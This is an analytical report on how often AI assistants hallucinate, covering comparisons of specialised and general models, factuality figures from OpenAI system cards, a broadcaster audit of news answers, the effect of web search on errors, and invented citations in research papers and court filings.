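A specialised model can look more reliable than a general-purpose one simply because people use it only for the task it was made for. Suppose a translation system mistranslates 4 sentences in every 100, and a general assistant mistranslates 2. The assistant's users also send it an equal number of trivia questions, and it gets 20 in every 100 of those wrong. Its overall error rate is 11 per cent, nearly three times the translation system's, although it is the better translator. The translation system has no error rate for trivia because it does not answer questions.

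Specialised models can hallucinate often in parts of their task where training data is scarce, and tests limited to common cases can miss this. The M2M translation model with 1.2 billion parameters hardly ever hallucinated between English and widely used languages such as French and German. But it hallucinated in nearly half of its translations for pairs with little or no training text, such as Romanian to Armenian and Afrikaans to Zulu.

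Ask Practical Law AI is similarly limited because it searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, not cases and statutes. Magesh and colleagues attribute its many incomplete answers to this smaller library. It would probably be more reliable than it was in the test if used only for topics the library covers.

### Where the claim holds

The table sets out how evenly the main studies treated the systems they compared.

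| Study | Same questions | Similar size | Same documents | Freedom to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* | Yes | No | Yes | Not measured |
| *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* | Yes | No | Yes | Not measured |
| Kim, Jeong and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Usually cost as much as an error |
| *CareMedEval dataset* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Multiple choice |
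| Feng and colleagues | Yes | Unknown | No, each used its own search | No separate score |
| Magesh and colleagues | Yes | Unknown | No, GPT-4 had none | GPT-4 told not to hedge |

None of these studies compares a current general model with a task-specific one, so that version of the claim is untested. The older results are mixed. Some small general models hallucinated more than fine-tuned summarisers, but GPT-3.5 did not. In translation, which type of model hallucinated more depended on the language.

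The medical evidence so far does not support the claim that general-purpose models hallucinate more than domain-specialised ones. In the one comparison that measured hallucination directly, the general models hallucinated less. They were also newer and probably larger, so this result does not show that medical training makes models hallucinate. In the best-matched comparison, most pairs of models were about equally accurate.

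The claim that specialised tools hallucinate less has the most support when a tool that can search a specialised library is compared with a general model that has no documents. The legal tools did hallucinate less than GPT-4, but this advantage comes from retrieval, and general assistants can now search too. In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians still preferred the specialised tool when both could search, but nobody has yet counted hallucinations in such a comparison.

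## Errors observed in deployed assistants

Benchmark error rates are a poor guide to how often assistants make mistakes in ordinary use. OpenAI has measured errors on samples of real ChatGPT conversations, and journalists and fact-checkers have audited assistants that search the web. But most publicly known errors are ones that somebody had a reason to check, especially invented court cases.

### Error rates in ChatGPT conversations

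For the GPT-5 system card, the safety document released with the model in August 2025, OpenAI tested four models on prompts from real ChatGPT users. The models could browse the web. The table gives the results from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
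| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

These figures imply that gpt-5-thinking made about one incorrect claim for every three responses, but fewer than one response in twenty had a major error. Either most of the incorrect claims were minor, or a few responses contained many of them.

Aigazine reports from the later GPT-5.2 system card that GPT-5 Thinking got 1.1 per cent of claims wrong and made a major error in 7.3 per cent of responses, compared with 0.8 and 5.8 per cent for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Since the earlier card, GPT-5 Thinking's rate of incorrect claims had fallen by three quarters, while its rate of responses with major errors had risen by half. A change in the model is unlikely to move the two rates in opposite directions, so OpenAI had probably changed the sample or the grading, and rates from different cards are therefore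 not comparable.

OpenAI used a grading model with web access to produce the GPT-5.2 figures. A web search can't show whether a summary misstates a contract that the user pasted in. Measurements of this kind probably miss many cases where a response misrepresents a source text, so they can't establish whether factual errors are the more common type.

Real conversations seem much easier for assistants than factual benchmarks. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, two versions of ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model answered 49 and 52 per cent of SimpleQA questions wrongly. gpt-5-main got fewer than 10 per cent of its claims wrong on production traffic with browsing.

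In its 2026 system cards, OpenAI reports results on a harder sample of conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that on this sample, the new model's individual claims were 23 per cent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3 per cent less often, because it made more claims per response.

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *GPT 5.5* that this test should slightly favour any new model, because it consists of conversations in which older models failed. The new model may make different mistakes on questions that the old ones got right, but nobody flagged those conversations, so they aren't in the test.

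OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 on flagged conversations, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the Astra card, OpenAI says it expects error rates in production to be much lower than those on flagged conversations.

Reported hallucination rates can also change after publication. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the launch announcement first gave hallucination rates of 4.2 per cent for Astra and 12.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Within hours OpenAI changed these to 2 and 9.4 per cent, and by the next evening it had restored the original figures. A spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which is a lot when the rate is 4 per cent. Anka Reuel and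 Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that the system card did not give the number of test items.

Relative improvements are even harder to interpret. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that OpenAI announced the model made 52.5 per cent fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on medical, legal and financial prompts. The hallucination rate could have fallen from 40 to 19 per cent, or from 2 to just under 1 per cent.

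The GPT-5.6 card also describes a test closer to ordinary use. OpenAI took a uniform sample of past ChatGPT conversations without images or other media, from users who allow it to use their data. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a new final reply to each conversation, and another model checked for several kinds of misbehaviour, including "fabricated facts". OpenAI calls the rate "very low" and acknowledges that the judge for this category is imprecise. This category is probably narrower than factual error, because the judge relies on the model's written reasoning and could easily miss a false answer that is treated as true in that reasoning.

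### Audits of answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 questions that audiences had asked to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In each prompt, they told the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 responses in 14 languages.

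Forty-five per cent of the responses had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 per cent. These cover missing sources, false attributions and claims that the cited page does not support. Accuracy problems came next, at 20 per cent.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
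| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Every assistant had significant accuracy problems in between 18 and 22 per cent of responses, so sourcing problems were clearly more common overall only because of Gemini. The other three assistants combined had sourcing problems in about 18 per cent of responses. For Copilot and Perplexity, accuracy problems were more common than sourcing problems.

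Gemini gave no direct link in 42 per cent of its responses. This is a sourcing problem but not a hallucination, because a missing link makes a claim hard to check without making it false. In 54 per cent, Gemini used phrases such as "according to RTVE" that its links contradicted or that nobody could verify. The EBU suspects that the request to use a particular broadcaster's material may have encouraged such attributions. If so, people who don't make such requests would see them less often.

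The accuracy rating combines several kinds of error that have different causes. Outdated answers were among the most common. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot also contradicted itself by giving the date of Francis's death in the same response. Copilot also wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.

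Other claims had never been true. Perplexity stated that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law does not regulate it. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they had not been and suggested that the user was thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days because their spacecraft had malfunctioned.

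Some errors came from misreading a source. Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited made clear that the tariffs were a punishment for the two countries' failure to act against fentanyl trafficking. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

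An assistant makes a wrong attribution when it credits a statement to the wrong person or outlet, even if the statement is true. ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's description of a minerals deal to President Zelensky, although the article it cited named the minister. Gemini credited CBC News with an account of the Los Angeles fires, but none of its five links led to CBC. Direct quotes also had significant problems in 12 per cent of the 1,053 responses that contained them. Perplexity, for example, changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks.

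The choice of questions affected these rates, as it does in benchmarks. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47 per cent of responses about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, but in 9 per cent of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The journalists worked for news organisations that may lose readers to AI assistants, and a stricter or more lenient group could have judged a different share of responses to have "significant" problems.

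The assistants have also changed since the study, which tested ChatGPT when it was still using GPT-4o. Among the BBC's own ratings, the share of responses with a significant problem had already fallen from 51 to 37 per cent in the about six months since an earlier BBC study, although the share with accuracy problems fell only from 31 to 25 per cent. The comparison is approximate because the BBC had used paid versions of some assistants in the earlier study.

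In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars. Several models repeated the misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had published its fact checks.

Full Fact's benchmark produced more favourable results than the August analysis. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how the charity's staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks, then assessed by hand the responses to 22 questions on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. The two results do not conflict, because the benchmark covered established topics, while the August analysis focused on claims that were already misleading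 people.

The recurring faults in the benchmark were subtler. Models presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. The second fault is hard to classify under any scheme, because each sentence may be correct for England but mislead a reader in Scotland.

### How search changes the mix of errors

Search reduces errors of recall. OpenAI reports that on FActScore, a test in which models write biographies, o3's hallucination rate was 24.2 per cent without search and 5.7 per cent with it. For gpt-5-thinking, the rate fell from 3.7 to 1.0 per cent. Search made less difference on LongFact questions about well-documented concepts, where o3's rate fell from 5.9 to 4.5 per cent.

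But an assistant can also misread the pages it retrieves, so the same false sentence can have several causes. The table shows four ways an assistant could come to write in May 2025 that Francis was still pope, with the type of each error under Zhang and colleagues' scheme.

| What the assistant did | Type of hallucination |
|---|---|
| Answered from its weights without searching | Fact-conflicting |
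| Found an old page and repeated it | Fact-conflicting |
| Found a page naming Leo XIV and ignored it | Fact- and input-conflicting |
| Found a page naming no pope and filled the gap from its weights | Fact- and input-conflicting |

The user sees the same sentence in each case, but the remedies differ. The first assistant needed to search, the second needed a more recent page, and the other two needed to follow the page they had. If each error can have only one label, the last two could go under either heading.

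An outside auditor often can't tell which of these happened, because the links in a response aren't necessarily the pages the assistant drew on. When ChatGPT named Francis as pope, it linked to the Wikipedia article about Yle, the Finnish broadcaster that had asked the question. Yle's reviewers described such links as "ceremonial citations". The developer can record what the search returned, so it could classify the errors much more reliably.

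Search also seems to make assistants less likely to abstain. In the EBU study, they refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. The report also cites the company NewsGuard, which found that chatbots declined to answer 31 per cent of its questions about the news in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had adopted live search. NewsGuard saw this as one reason false answers rose over the same period. Search can therefore lower the error rate on questions an assistant would have answered anyway, but add errors on questions it would previously have declined.

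This fits the pattern in HalluHard, where search removed most faulty references but left many claims that misreported a real source. Users probably find misreported sources harder to notice than faulty references, because a link to a real page makes a claim look checkable.

### Invented references in research and in court

Researchers at Deakin University in Australia had ChatGPT write six literature reviews on three psychiatric conditions and checked all 176 citations. Mallett (2025), in *Study*, reports that 35 of the cited works, or 20 per cent, did not exist. Another 64 were real but had errors such as a wrong date or page number, and 77 were correct. More than half of the citations were therefore either fabricated or contained errors, but the article's headline describes them all as fabricated.

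Nearly all the invented references came with a DOI, a permanent identifier that links to a paper online. Of these DOIs, 64 per cent led to a real paper on an unrelated subject and the rest did not work. A reader would have to open the link and compare titles to discover the error. The study is an experiment on a particular kind of request, so it doesn't show how often fabricated references reach published research.

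Invented references in court filings have left a much larger record. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers suing an airline used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, they submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, partly for standing by the fake decisions after the problem came to light.

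The list had about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,455 by 17 May 2026. The legal software company Vaquill reports that it had 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States. Based on these totals, the list grew by about five cases a day both before and after 17 May 2026. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes an eightfold rise in a year, comparing the 12 months before June 2026 with the previous 12 months. That rise is consistent with the steady growth in 2026 if most of the acceleration came in 2025.

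### Which errors people notice

Fake citations are prominent partly because they are easy to prove. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look up the cases cited against them, and a search of a legal database usually shows whether a case exists. If the case doesn't exist, the judge may describe the error in a public decision.

People often ask for a summary because they don't want to read the original, so they are unlikely to check one against the other. Even a reader who compares the two may miss a slight change of meaning. In the EBU study, ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", where its source suggested that he lacked "preparation". A journalist at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, whose task was to compare the two, considered the difference very relevant, but an ordinary reader would probably not have noticed it.

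Suppose an assistant invents 100 citations and slightly distorts 900 summaries. If people catch half of the invented citations and 1 per cent of the distorted summaries, they will record 50 invented citations and 9 distorted summaries. Invented citations then make up 85 per cent of the recorded errors but only 10 per cent of all errors. OpenAI's flagged conversations have the same bias, because users can flag only the errors they notice.

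Charlotin's list is still good evidence of harm. Lawyers have paid fines, opponents have spent time looking for cases that don't exist, and judges complain that the problem distracts from the disputes before them. The news audits are weaker evidence, since they found errors that could mislead people about the law or their entitlements but did not follow anyone who acted on them. Some people probably would act on such errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, says that people tend to follow wrong automated advice partly because they overlook signs of error and partly because they rate the system above their own judgement.

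The list can't show how often assistants invent cases, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have prepared with AI. It also leaves out fake citations that no court noticed and those that a lawyer caught before filing. The total could rise because models invent more cases, because more people use them, or because courts check more carefully. Charlotin is testing a tool that looks for hallucinated citations before a document reaches the court. If lawyers adopt such tools, the total could fall even if models invent as many citations as before.
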